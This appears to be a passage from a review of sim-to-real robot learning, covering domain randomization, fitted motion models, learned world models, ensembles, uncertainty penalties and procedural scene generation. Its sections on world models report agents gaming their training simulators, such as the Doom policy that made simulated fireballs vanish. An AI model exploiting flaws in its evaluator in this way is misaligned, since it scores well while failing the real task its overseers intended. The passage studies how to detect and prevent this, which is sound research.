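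A random force can stand in for many different errors. If a real object is heavier than its simulated version by Δm, then at acceleration a the error is equivalent to a missing force of Δm × a. A policy can't learn the object's mass from random forces, because they don't depend on the motion as the missing force does, but it does learn to correct its course when something moves unexpectedly. Tan and colleagues made the same connection, and on Minitaur they found that random pushes and random parameters had similar effects.

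Random pushes had nevertheless failed to make up for the flaws in Minitaur's original simulator. One likely reason is that delay affects the robot's corrections. A policy that learned to recover from pushes without delay may overreact when its information is out of date.

Memory did not help the arm, although it had helped in Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing experiment. With random parameters, adding an LSTM cut successful reaches from 13 of 21 attempts to 3. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for the policy to identify the physics, or that the networks needed more tuning.

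### Leaving out the physics of walking

A simulator for navigation can be simplified more radically, because the policy that chooses a route doesn't have to move the legs. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, a learned policy uses a depth image and the direction of the goal to choose, once a second, how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn. A separate program, the low-level controller, moves the legs to produce those speeds.

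The researchers trained the navigation policy in two kinds of simulator. With full physics, a low-level controller set the torque in each joint 240 times a second, and the Bullet physics engine computed how the legs and ground affected each other. Without physics, the program moved the robot directly to where the chosen speeds would take it after one second, or left it in place if it would hit something.

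Researchers used two simulation programs, Habitat and iGibson, and three simulated four-legged robots, A1, Aliengo and Spot. For every combination, they trained three policies, each for three days on eight graphics processors, and tested them in 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned buildings. Policies trained without physics usually did better, even in tests with full physics. In one such test with A1, they succeeded in 62.1% of episodes, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with physics. The full-physics policies also transferred poorly between programs. A1 policies trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of episodes in Habitat and 22.3% in iGibson, although both programs used the Bullet physics engine.

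The real-world tests took place in a 325-square-metre office lobby with sofas, tables and bookshelves. A Spot robot followed five routes averaging 10 metres. For each training condition, the researchers ran three policies once on each route, for a total of 15 episodes. They counted a near-collision whenever Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Its safety system was set to intervene at 10 centimetres.

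| Training simulator | Real success | Path efficiency (SPL) | Actions per episode | Near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 40% | 28.2 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Full physics, iGibson | About 67% | 46.6 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| No physics, Habitat | 100% | 82.7 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| No physics, noise measured one direction at a time | 100% | 87.8 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| No physics, noise measured in all directions at once | 100% | 88.8 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

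For the last two rows, the researchers commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds in an empty room and recorded the difference between its commanded and actual speeds. They took 6,000 measurements for each row, moving the robot in one direction at a time for the first and in all directions together for the second. They then fitted a bell curve to the errors in each direction and added random errors from these curves to the policy's actions in training. This made the robot's paths more efficient, but its success rate was already 100%.

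These results don't support varying a simulator's errors. The physics-free simulator used the same simple rule of motion in every episode. Its buildings varied widely, but so did those in the full-physics simulators. The fitted noise changed from one action to the next, but it always came from the same distribution, which was based on measurements of the robot.

It is also doubtful that the full-physics simulator modelled Spot more accurately. The researchers couldn't reproduce the walking software that Boston Dynamics supplies with Spot, so they trained the full-physics policies with a different low-level controller, which often followed commands badly and could become unstable at high speed. Those policies learned to command low speeds, which the real robot didn't need. The Boston Dynamics software followed commands well. In the measurements with all directions combined, its forward speed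 error averaged 0.002 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.054, while the speed limit was 0.5. Moving the simulated robot to where each command would take it was therefore a fairly accurate model of Spot for a policy that chooses a speed once a second.

### When a faster simulator looks like a better one

The physics-free simulator was also much faster. For the A1 robot, a policy trained without physics completed about 500 million steps in three days, while one trained with physics completed about 50 million in seven. At one action per second, this is roughly 16 years of practice against a year and a half. The policy trained without physics had a success rate 12 percentage points higher, even in tests with full physics.

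Comparing policies after equal training time is useful in practice, because engineers have limited computing power and time. But it can't show whether leaving out physics helps in itself, since a simpler simulator may run faster and give a policy more practice in the same time. Testing that requires giving the policies equal practice as well. If the advantage then disappeared, a faster program that kept the omitted physics should work just as well.

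Speed may not be the main reason that leaving out physics helped. Habitat and iGibson both used Bullet, and Habitat ran more than ten times as fast, yet its full-physics policies succeeded in only 6 of 15 episodes on the real Spot, compared with about 10 for those from iGibson. This doesn't rule speed out, because the two programs also differ in other ways and the samples are small. The researchers attribute the advantage of leaving out physics to both more experience and less overfitting to the simulator's physics.

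An accurate simulator can be fast. The one that Hwangbo and colleagues built for ANYmal, which used neural networks to model the motors, ran at nearly 500,000 time steps a second, about a thousand times faster than real time. They could train each policy in at most eleven hours on one personal computer. The networks took about half of the running time, but without them in training, the robot fell instead of walking.

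### A navigation robot that needed realistic motion

A result in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Guillaume Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict *Rethinking Sim2Real*. The wheeled robot they trained to navigate did best when the simulator modelled its motion realistically. Three times a second, the robot chose a turning speed and a forward speed of up to 1 metre per second, without stopping to compute. It was still carrying out its last decision while it computed the next, so it had to anticipate where it would be.

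A full model of such a robot would include its mass, friction, motors and control software. The researchers used a simpler model that describes only how the robot's speed responds to a command. If v* is the commanded speed, v the actual speed and a the acceleration, the acceleration changes at the rate

f²(v* − v) − 2ζfa.

The first term pulls the robot towards the commanded speed, and the second damps the movement so that it settles. The frequency f sets how quickly the robot responds, and ζ sets the strength of the damping. f and ζ each have separate values for speeding up and slowing down in both driving and turning, which makes eight numbers. The researchers estimated these from recordings of the real robot and updated the simulated motion 30 times a second.

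They compared this agent with two others. One moved in 25-centimetre jumps or 10-degree turns, which the researchers converted into speeds for the robot. The other chose from the same speeds as the main agent, but speed changes were instant in its simulator. They tested each agent in 2,500 simulated episodes and in 20 real ones in a large office.

| Motion in the training simulator | Success in that simulator | Success with the fitted motion model | Success on the real robot |
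|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jumps and turns | 92.7% | 58.2% | 15% |
| Instant changes of speed | 98.0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Fitted to the robot | 97.4% | 97.4% | 40% |

The last two rows make the fairer comparison because those agents had the same choice of actions. On the real robot they succeeded in 4 and 8 of 20 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated result is much clearer. An agent that had learned to navigate almost perfectly with instant changes of speed was nearly useless once the robot took time to respond. The paper gives a single training length, 200 million steps, so differences in the amount of training probably don't explain this.

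The two navigation studies are easier to reconcile if accuracy means how well the simulator models what the policy controls. Spot's policy gave one command a second and moved the robot at no more than half a metre per second, and good walking software carried out the commands. Guillaume Bono's robot moved twice as fast and acted three times as often, so its slow response to commands mattered more. In both studies, a simple model of motion fitted to recordings improved the results without the need to simulate every force on the robot.

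Even with the fitted motion, success fell from 97.4% in simulation to 40% on the robot. The agent sometimes gave up on a doorway after getting stuck there briefly. Guillaume Bono and colleagues suspect that it learned to treat blocked routes as permanently closed because blockages were too rare in training. They cleared its memory every ten seconds to make it try again. A conventional program that planned routes on a map succeeded in 80% of the real episodes, though it collided more often than the learned agent. The learned agent reached 55%, even after further training in a scan of the same building.

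### Learning a skill without noise

Accurate training conditions may also fail to produce the best agent because they make learning harder. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, using 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The title refers to a tennis player who practises indoors, without wind, before a match outside.

The researchers changed the games by adding random numbers to the probabilities of what would happen next, then rescaling them to add up to 1. A small amount of this noise gave normally impossible events a slight chance of happening. They trained one group of agents in the noisy game and another in the original, then tested both in the noisy game. In one PacMan maze, agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels and with both learning methods. The averages covered 500 agents per condition, so the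 difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They found the same effect in some of the other games, and when they changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle moved.

In the noisy test, agents trained without noise did as well as or better than agents trained with noise if both had encountered much the same situations and actions in training. If the agents trained without noise had missed many of these, the agents trained with noise did better.

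This is evidence against training in an exact copy of the test conditions, but it favours a cleaner simulator over a more varied one. The games were small enough for each agent to keep a table of values for situations and actions, and each agent trained for only 1,000 episodes. A robot faces far more situations, and it may never stumble in a noise-free simulator. Valassakis and colleagues give this as the intuition for applying random forces, which push the simulated robot into situations it would otherwise miss.

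### Correcting a simulator with recordings from the robot

Later work has made the case for accuracy using faster movements. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to copy athletic movements from videos of people, including a half-turn jump. They argue that randomization can make a policy too cautious for such movements, and that system identification may miss errors outside the parameters it adjusts.

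Their method corrects the simulator as a whole:

1. Train a policy in simulation to copy the movements, with some basic domain randomization.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the actions and resulting movements.
3. Replay the recorded actions in simulation, where the robot will move differently.
4. Train a second network to adjust each action so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
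5. Build this correction into the simulator and train the first policy further.
6. Run the improved policy on the real robot without the correction.

If s_t is the robot's state and a_t the policy's action at step t, the corrected simulator computes

s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t)),

where f_sim is the original simulator and Δ is the learned correction. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so that the simulated robot can jump and the real one can't. The correction then weakens the leg actions in simulation until that robot can't jump either, and the policy has to find a movement that works with weaker motors.

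Gao and colleagues report that their method followed the target movements more closely than system identification, domain randomization or a network that predicted the simulator's errors directly. They tested transfer from one simulator to two others and to the real G1 robot. They measured how closely the robot copied a set movement, which is narrower than robustness to new conditions. The first stage used randomization, so the final policy had also seen some variety in training.

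The correction works only through the robot's actions, so it can't reproduce an effect that no action could cause. It may also be wrong for movements unlike those in the recordings. Hwangbo and colleagues had a similar problem with their motor network, whose average error rose from 0.74 newton metres on held-out recordings to 0.97 on movements by the trained policy. They also found that the simulated robot shook unnaturally unless the recordings covered a wide range of movement frequencies.

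*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) describes an attempt to make four-legged robots run faster by using a better model of their motors.

### Which tasks need accurate contact physics

The table below arranges the four clearest comparisons by how accurate and how varied their physics was. A dash means that the researchers reported no robot results for that combination.

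| Study | Accurate, narrow | Accurate, broad | Inaccurate, narrow | Inaccurate, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Larger reality gap than with variety | Nine of nine runs stayed upright | Poor | Poor, with random pushes only |
| Hwangbo and colleagues | – | Walked reliably | – | Fell before one step |
| Xie and colleagues | Trotted at up to 1.1 m/s | Trotted at up to 0.9 m/s | – | – |
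| Guillaume Bono and colleagues | 8 of 20 | – | 3 or 4 of 20 | – |

The arm experiment is hard to classify because its simulator was only partly calibrated. It is also unclear which simulator in *Rethinking Sim2Real* modeled Spot more accurately. None of these studies compares an accurate simulator that has little variation with an inaccurate one that varies the property it gets wrong. Only Tan and colleagues tested both accurate and inaccurate physics with and without variation, and the pushes they added to the inaccurate simulator left its motor errors unchanged.

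The tests also provide more evidence about motors and delays than about contact. Tan and colleagues kept most of Bullet's contact settings at their defaults and varied only friction. Xie and colleagues left friction out of their robustness tests because it had caused them no significant trouble. Hwangbo and colleagues used an accurate contact model but didn't compare it with a cruder one. So for walking on firm ground, the evidence for modeling motors accurately is stronger than the evidence for modeling foot contact accurately.

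Navigation needs even less contact physics if the robot has a reliable low-level controller and only has to avoid obstacles. The simulator still has to roughly match how the robot responds to commands, especially at high speed. *Rethinking Sim2Real* suggests that the same simplification could work for rearranging objects if the robot already has reliable skills for picking up, placing and opening things. Without those skills, the robot has to learn to grip, so the simulator has to model contact.

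When the policy itself handles an object, the need for accurate physics depends on whether the policy can correct a mistake in time. The arm trained with guessed friction and random forces usually pushed the block to its target, and it could detect the block drifting and push again. In the sliding task, the object moved freely once the plate tilted, and even the best policy usually failed. Incorrect friction in the simulator may have been the cause, but the researchers didn't test a version with measured friction.

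A robot has little time to correct mistakes when it turns an object in its fingers, catches one or lands from a jump, and small differences in contact can determine whether it succeeds. *Rethinking Sim2Real* lists dexterous manipulation and low-level walking among the tasks that still need detailed physics. For manipulation, this is still mostly an expectation, because none of these experiments changed the accuracy of contact while keeping the motors, the variety in the simulation and the amount of practice the same.

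## Agents trained inside learned models, 2018 to 2021

In the robot tests, researchers used recordings to correct an existing simulator, for example by modelling ANYmal's motors. A world model is learned entirely from recordings. Its errors depend on which situations the recordings contain, so nobody chooses the errors or sets their range.

### How to learn a simulator from recordings

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, describe the basic procedure. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. A neural network f̂ takes s and a and predicts s′, and training adjusts the network to minimise its average squared error over N recorded steps,

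(1/N) Σ ‖s′ − f̂(s, a)‖².

To simulate an episode, a program gives the network a starting state and the policy's first action. It then feeds each predicted state back in with the policy's next action. The policy trains on these episodes as it would in any other simulator. Researchers usually cycle through running the policy on the real system to collect more recordings, retraining the network on them, and training the policy further inside the network.

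The network predicts well in situations that appear often in the recordings but can be far off elsewhere. Suppose an engineer records a robot vacuum cleaner driving slowly through the middle of several rooms. The recordings never show the vacuum hitting a corner at full speed, so the network might predict that the vacuum passes straight through.

This matters because a policy affects which situations come up. In most uses of machine learning, situations that are rare in the training data are also rare later, so errors in them do little harm. But if the network wrongly predicts a high reward for driving into corners, training will send the vacuum into corners increasingly often. Kurutach and colleagues write that policy training steers towards the areas where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate. Testing the network on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because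 those recordings cover the same familiar situations. Simulating more episodes helps with the optimisation bias that comes from training on too few simulators, but it doesn't help here, because the same network generates every episode.

This happened with Swimmer, a simple jointed body that has to swim forwards. The physics engine MuJoCo served as the "real" system, so true performance could be measured at any time. When a policy was trained inside a single network, its predicted score rose by the end of each round of training while its true score fell.

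### A Doom player that stopped the monsters from firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 episodes is above 750.

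The method had five steps:

1. Record 10,000 episodes in which the player acts at random.
2. Train one network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. Train a second network, which has a memory, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. This network is the simulator.
4. Evolve a policy inside the simulator to survive as long as possible. The policy is a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable values. It receives the 64 numbers and the contents of the second network's memory.
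5. Run the policy in the actual game without further training.

In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, certain movements could make it vanish. Neither trick works in the actual game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. First, the simulator was only approximate, and the policy could reach situations unlike those the random player had recorded. Second, the policy received the simulator's internal memory, which is like letting a player read the game engine's working data, so evolutionary search could find movements that pushed this memory into states where no fireballs appeared.

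### Making the learned game more random

The second network predicts a probability distribution for the next frame, built from several overlapping bell curves, and the program draws the frame at random from that distribution. This lets the network represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing.

The temperature, τ, controls how the program samples from the network's learned distribution of outcomes. At τ = 1 it uses the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the actual game.

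| Temperature in training | Score in the learned model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random play in the actual game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the policies needed no special strategy to score well. The simulator could not switch from the outcome in which a monster waits to the one in which it shoots.

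Most of the improvement came from raising the temperature from 0.50 to 1.00, which increased the score in the real game from 196 to 868. This is weak evidence for training in inaccurate simulators, because the added randomness made the simulator more faithful. At a temperature of 1.00, the simulator reproduces the distribution that the network learned from the recordings, while at lower temperatures it leaves out events that occur in the real game.

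Raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.15 is better evidence, because it made the game more random than the recordings suggested, and the real score rose again, from 868 to 1,092. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the 100 episodes, the difference is probably not due to luck in the test episodes, but it could be due to luck in training, since each temperature's score seems to come from a single policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation is that extra randomness makes it harder for the policy to exploit the model's flaws. For example, a movement that usually stops a monster from firing becomes less reliable when unlikely outcomes happen more often.

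At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game dropped to 753, barely enough to solve the task. Ha and Schmidhuber say too much randomness makes the simulated game too difficult to learn from. This policy did play more safely, though, and its scores varied less. Its scores in the model and the game differed by 21 points, the smallest gap of the five, but the policy trained at 1.15 survived about 45% longer in the real game.

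The temperature stayed the same throughout each training run, so this was noise within episodes, like the noise in Jakobi's simulated Khepera in 1995. There too, a moderate amount worked better than none or twice as much. But the noise in Doom affected the whole simulated world, including what the monsters did, not just the sensors and wheels, so it could disrupt tricks that depended on the monsters. The noise could not supply anything missing from the recordings, but the model did not need to reproduce every detail. For example, it could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

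### Training several models on the same data

Kurutach and colleagues varied the simulator itself by training several networks, called an ensemble. Their method works like this:

1. Run the current policy on the real system and add the results to the recordings. Each round added 3,000 steps, or 6,000 for a simulated humanoid.
2. Train all the networks on these recordings. They differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
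3. Simulate episodes for the policy, picking one network at random to predict each step.
4. After every five updates to the policy, check in how many of the networks it has improved. If the share falls below 70% and doesn't soon recover, stop and collect new recordings.

The ensemble resembles domain randomization, but the differences between simulators come from training rather than from ranges an engineer sets. These differences tend to be small where recordings are plentiful and larger where recordings are scarce. An exploit that depends on one network's mistake will often fail when another network makes the prediction.

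The researchers compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks with a single network, keeping the rest of the training method the same. Performance kept improving as they added networks, most clearly for a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah and a four-legged body called Ant. They explain that these bodies are harder to model, which leaves more errors for a policy to exploit. The complete method matched the best model-free methods, which learn directly from the real system, with roughly a hundredth of the data. That figure reflects the whole method, not just the ensemble.

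Of the ways tested to use five networks, picking a new one at every step was the most reliable. Averaging the five predictions, or taking their median, let the policy overfit on Half Cheetah. Keeping the same network for a whole episode could also lead to overfitting.

This last result seems to conflict with Jakobi's advice to change errors between episodes. But Jakobi was worried about noise whose character never changed, while Kurutach and colleagues had only a handful of networks, and a policy could go further and further into the errors of any one of them. Suppose one network in five has a certain error, and a trick works only if the error lasts ten steps in a row. If the network stays fixed for each episode, the trick works in a fifth of episodes. If the program picks a network at random at every step, the chance of picking the flawed one ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in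 ten million. Switching gives less protection against tricks that need only a single step.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

An ensemble can also show where its predictions are unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with networks trained on 2,000 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, with a gap in the middle. The networks agreed close to the data and tended to disagree far from it.

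Chua and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the system itself, which more data can't remove. The second arises when a network has too little data to predict a system, even a regular one. A single network can learn to estimate the first kind by predicting a range of outcomes instead of one. But this estimate was unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where the predicted range sometimes shrank to nothing or grew enormously. They therefore estimated the second kind from the differences between several networks' predictions.

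They trained five networks, each on its own random sample of the recordings. Each sample had as many steps as the full set, but some appeared more than once and others not at all, so that each network missed about 37% of the recorded steps. Instead of training a policy, their method planned each action:

1. Propose many possible sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence 20 times, spreading the simulations across the five networks.
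3. Find the sequence with the highest average reward, improving the proposals over several rounds.
4. Carry out only its first action, then plan again from the new state.

A sequence that scores well in only one network therefore tends to have a low average score. Chua and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching, pushing, and running with Half Cheetah. An ensemble of five networks that predicted ranges of outcomes did best on every task except the pole. Overall, a single network that predicted ranges came second, an ensemble that predicted single outcomes third, and a single network that predicted single outcomes last. The ensemble improved results with both kinds of prediction, but learning how random the outcomes were helped at least as much.

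On Half Cheetah, the method needed 1/8 as much data as one leading model-free method, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and 1/125 as much as another. Part of this reduction again comes from planning and from having a model at all.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Networks that agree can still be wrong. The prediction of network k can be written as

f̂ₖ(s, a) = f(s, a) + c(s, a) + dₖ(s, a),

where f is what really happens, c is an error that all the networks share, and dₖ is the part specific to network k. Disagreement between the networks measures only how much dₖ varies. Averaging many networks tends to cancel dₖ but leaves c unchanged.

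For example, suppose a robot vacuum needs 10 centimetres to stop on wet tiles, but all the recordings come from dry carpet. Five networks predict stopping distances of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 centimetres. These predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.14 centimetres, but their average is 6 centimetres too short. A policy trained on any mixture of these networks will brake too late on the tiles.

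Networks can share an error because the recordings leave out a situation, as in this example, or because a faulty sensor distorted all of them. Giving each network a different sample of the recordings doesn't help in either case. The networks may also lack an input they need. Kurutach and colleagues left out information about contact with the ground in four of their six tasks, including Half Cheetah and Ant, so none of their networks received it directly.

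Networks of the same design may also share its limitations. Chua and colleagues found that a linear model could not represent Half Cheetah's movements well enough to control it. If five linear models were trained on ever more data from the same source, their disagreement would shrink towards zero, but their shared error would remain. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they can still extrapolate beyond their data in similar ways.

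Collecting new recordings with the improved policy can correct some of the learned model's errors. If the policy exploits a false prediction, it will try the same behaviour on the real system, and the recordings will show what actually happens. This removes the error instead of varying it, but the behaviour may crash a physical robot. New recordings also can't fix an error caused by a missing input or a faulty sensor.

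### Using the model for only a few steps

Researchers can also keep the policy away from a model's errors by limiting how long each simulation runs. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) did this in *When to Trust Your Model* with a method called MBPO. It picks a state from the real recordings, runs the policy in the model for k steps, and then starts again from another real state. Each simulated sequence is called a rollout. Short rollouts give errors less time to build up and the policy less chance to move far from the data.

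Janner and colleagues prove a bound that shows why long simulations are risky. Let ε be the model's average error at each step, measured as the largest difference between the probability it gives to any event and the true probability. If the policy is the same one that collected the data, its real return can fall below its simulated return by at most

2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 1%, this comes to 198 r_max. The highest possible return is 100 r_max, so the bound guarantees nothing.

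For rollouts of k steps from real states, the corresponding bound is 2k r_max ε / (1 − γ), which is 2 r_max for one step and 30 r_max for fifteen. When the policy has changed since it collected the data, the bound has further terms that shrink as k grows, so the best rollout length is a compromise. Under the most cautious form of the bound, the best choice is not to use the model at all. The researchers justified using it by measuring how well their models predicted the results of new policies, and found that the predictions improved with more data.

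"When to Trust Your Model" (2019) compared rollout lengths in a learned model of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, whose episodes last 1,000 steps. The best results came from starting with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthening them to 15 steps. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

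On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO uses SAC to train its policy, so the main difference was the simulated data. MBPO also updated its policy more often for each real step, but SAC still learned more slowly on Hopper when it did the same without a model.

The policies showed little sign of exploiting the model. For a trained Hopper policy, simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to predict lower returns than the policies earned. In the earlier Doom experiment, by contrast, the model predicted more than ten times the real score at low temperatures.

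MBPO limits rollout length but also keeps variety, using an ensemble of networks and picking one at random for each step. Janner and colleagues credit this combination with preventing the policy from exploiting model errors. But 500-step rollouts were not useful even with the ensemble, so variety between the models evidently could not make up for errors that built up over hundreds of steps.

A fixed rollout length can be too short where the model is accurate and too long where it is inaccurate. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore proposes ending each rollout when it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policy updates often use 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but the real steps remain essential for limiting the model's errors.

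### Penalising uncertain predictions

Exploitation is a greater danger when researchers have only a fixed set of recordings, because no new data can correct the model after the policy finds a flaw. In 2020, two groups working in this setting, known as offline reinforcement learning, lowered the reward wherever the model seemed unreliable.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r(s, a) with

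r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model. A policy therefore can't get a high penalised score just by exploiting the model. But nobody can calculate the true error without knowing how the real system behaves. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated it from the variance that their networks predicted, which carries no such guarantee.

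*MOReL* (2020) describes a stricter method that divides situations into known and unknown. The method measures the largest distance between any two networks' predictions (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a halt state with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their gentler penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar situations.

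Suppose a legitimate strategy scores 0.8 in the model with an uncertainty of 0.05, while a strategy that exploits a model error scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.4. The penalty subtracts λ times the uncertainty from each score. With λ = 0.25, the exploit still scores higher, at 0.90 against about 0.79. With λ = 1, it scores lower, at 0.60 against 0.75. But if all the networks make the same error, the exploit's uncertainty might also be 0.05. The penalty then lowers both scores equally, so the exploit scores higher at any λ.

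Yu and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary MBPO on standard offline tests. Since MBPO already switches between networks at random, this suggests that varying the model still leaves some errors an agent can exploit, and that a penalty can discourage it from doing so. The tests used simulated tasks, so the results don't show how well either method would work on a physical robot.

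### A learned simulator for a walking robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied an uncertainty penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model learned to predict the next eight observations from the last 32, at 50 per second. Five separate output layers each predicted the next observation, and the variance between their predictions served as u. In longer simulations, this variance rose along with the prediction error.

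The researchers then trained walking policies on recordings from an expert policy, varying the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but did badly on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2.0 or more, the policies stayed close to familiar situations and became too cautious. A penalty in between worked best, and the researchers report successfully deploying a policy on a physical robot.

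The simulator averaged the five predictions at every step, so the failures at low penalties are not a fair test of varied models. Kurutach and colleagues had already found that averaging let policies overfit and that switching randomly between models worked better. A closer test would train one policy with random switching and no penalty, another with averaging and a penalty, and a third with random switching and a penalty.

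Disagreement among the five output layers can also miss errors, because all five take their input from one shared network that summarises the recent observations. If that network drops an important detail, such as an early sign that a foot is slipping, none of the five can recover it, and they may agree on a wrong prediction. Five fully separate networks would make this less likely, but they would still be trained on the same recordings.

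In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their training in learned models, with occasional real-world tests to correct both the agent and the model. The remaining problems Yang lists include errors that build up over time and agents that exploit simulator flaws. Yang also describes building models that can estimate their own uncertainty as an open area of research.

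## Many generated scenes compared with fewer realistic ones

An agent that searches a home for a television relies on what the rooms look like, how they connect and where people tend to keep their televisions. A simulator can get all of this wrong even if it models the physics of the agent's wheels and motors accurately. Engineers can have a program generate thousands of rough houses, or they can build or scan a smaller number of faithful ones.

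### Building rooms and terrain by rule

In procedural generation, a program builds scenes using fixed rules and random choices. For example, ProcTHOR, which Matt Deitke and others published in 2022, builds a furnished house from a short specification, such as a two-bedroom house with a kitchen and a living area. Its standard training set contains 10,000 houses.

Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues (2023), in *Phone2Proc*, adapted ProcTHOR's tools to imitate particular real places. Their version takes the positions of walls and large furniture from a scan, then works like this:

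1. Put up the walls and divide the floor into rooms.
2. Fit doors and windows, choosing a model for each at random.
3. For each large piece of furniture, pick a random model of the same type and roughly the same size from a library. A table in the scan might become a coffee table, a side table or a dining table.
4. Check that no objects overlap.
5. Put small objects on the furniture, such as fruit on a counter, and scatter clutter on the floor.
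6. Draw the lights, colours and surface materials at random.

A computer with eight graphics processors can produce 1,000 versions of a place in about an hour.

Programs can build terrain in a similar way. The program in *Sim2Dust* makes a simulated moon surface by raising and lowering a flat sheet with broad random bumps, adding finer bumps and crater rims, and scattering rocks on top. It also randomises the settings of each layer, so some landscapes are rougher than others.

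The generated scenes differ in layout, colour and lighting, but they share the same rules and object library. ProcTHOR furnishes all its houses from about 1,600 object models, and its walls run in only two directions, at right angles to each other. If no rule places washing on a chair, it won't appear there in any of the 10,000 houses, or in any more generated with the same rules.

### 122 careful houses and 10,000 generated ones

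In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether having many houses can make up for a lack of realism. Their dataset has 211 simulated houses. Estate agents recreated most of them from real homes using interior design software, and professional 3D artists modelled the furniture, usually after real products.

The researchers trained agents to find one of six kinds of object, such as a bed or a toilet, using a colour camera and a position sensor. They trained each agent until it stopped improving, then tested it in scans of real buildings from two collections, HM3DSem and MP3D. The table also includes agents trained on other scans from these collections.

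| Training scenes | Number of scenes | Success in HM3DSem scans | Success in MP3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR, sample | 122 | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| ProcTHOR, full set | 10,000 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| HSSD | 122 | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| MP3D scans | 56 | 32.0% | 32.1% |
| HM3DSem scans | 145 | 48.1% | 30.8% |

(One passage of the paper gives 12.6% for HSSD in the MP3D scans, but its table and a later passage give 14.4%.)

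Training on 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses raised success in the HM3DSem scans by only about 3 percentage points, while switching from 122 ProcTHOR houses to 122 HSSD houses raised it by about 10 points. Adding more ProcTHOR houses can't make the set as a whole more like real houses.

However, the two datasets differ in more than realism. HSSD has fewer houses but more varied objects, with 18,656 different ones, about twelve times as many as ProcTHOR. An average HSSD house contains about 330 objects, close to the number in the HM3DSem scans, while a ProcTHOR house contains about 75. Objects that are near each other in real homes are also near each other more often in HSSD than in ProcTHOR.

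HSSD houses are also much larger, averaging 252 square metres of floor that the agent can reach, compared with 67 in ProcTHOR. Size probably doesn't explain the result for equal numbers of houses, because Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 ProcTHOR houses to match the sizes of the HSSD houses. They didn't test the other differences separately. An experiment that furnished ProcTHOR's layouts with HSSD's objects would show how much of the gain came from the objects and how much from their arrangement.

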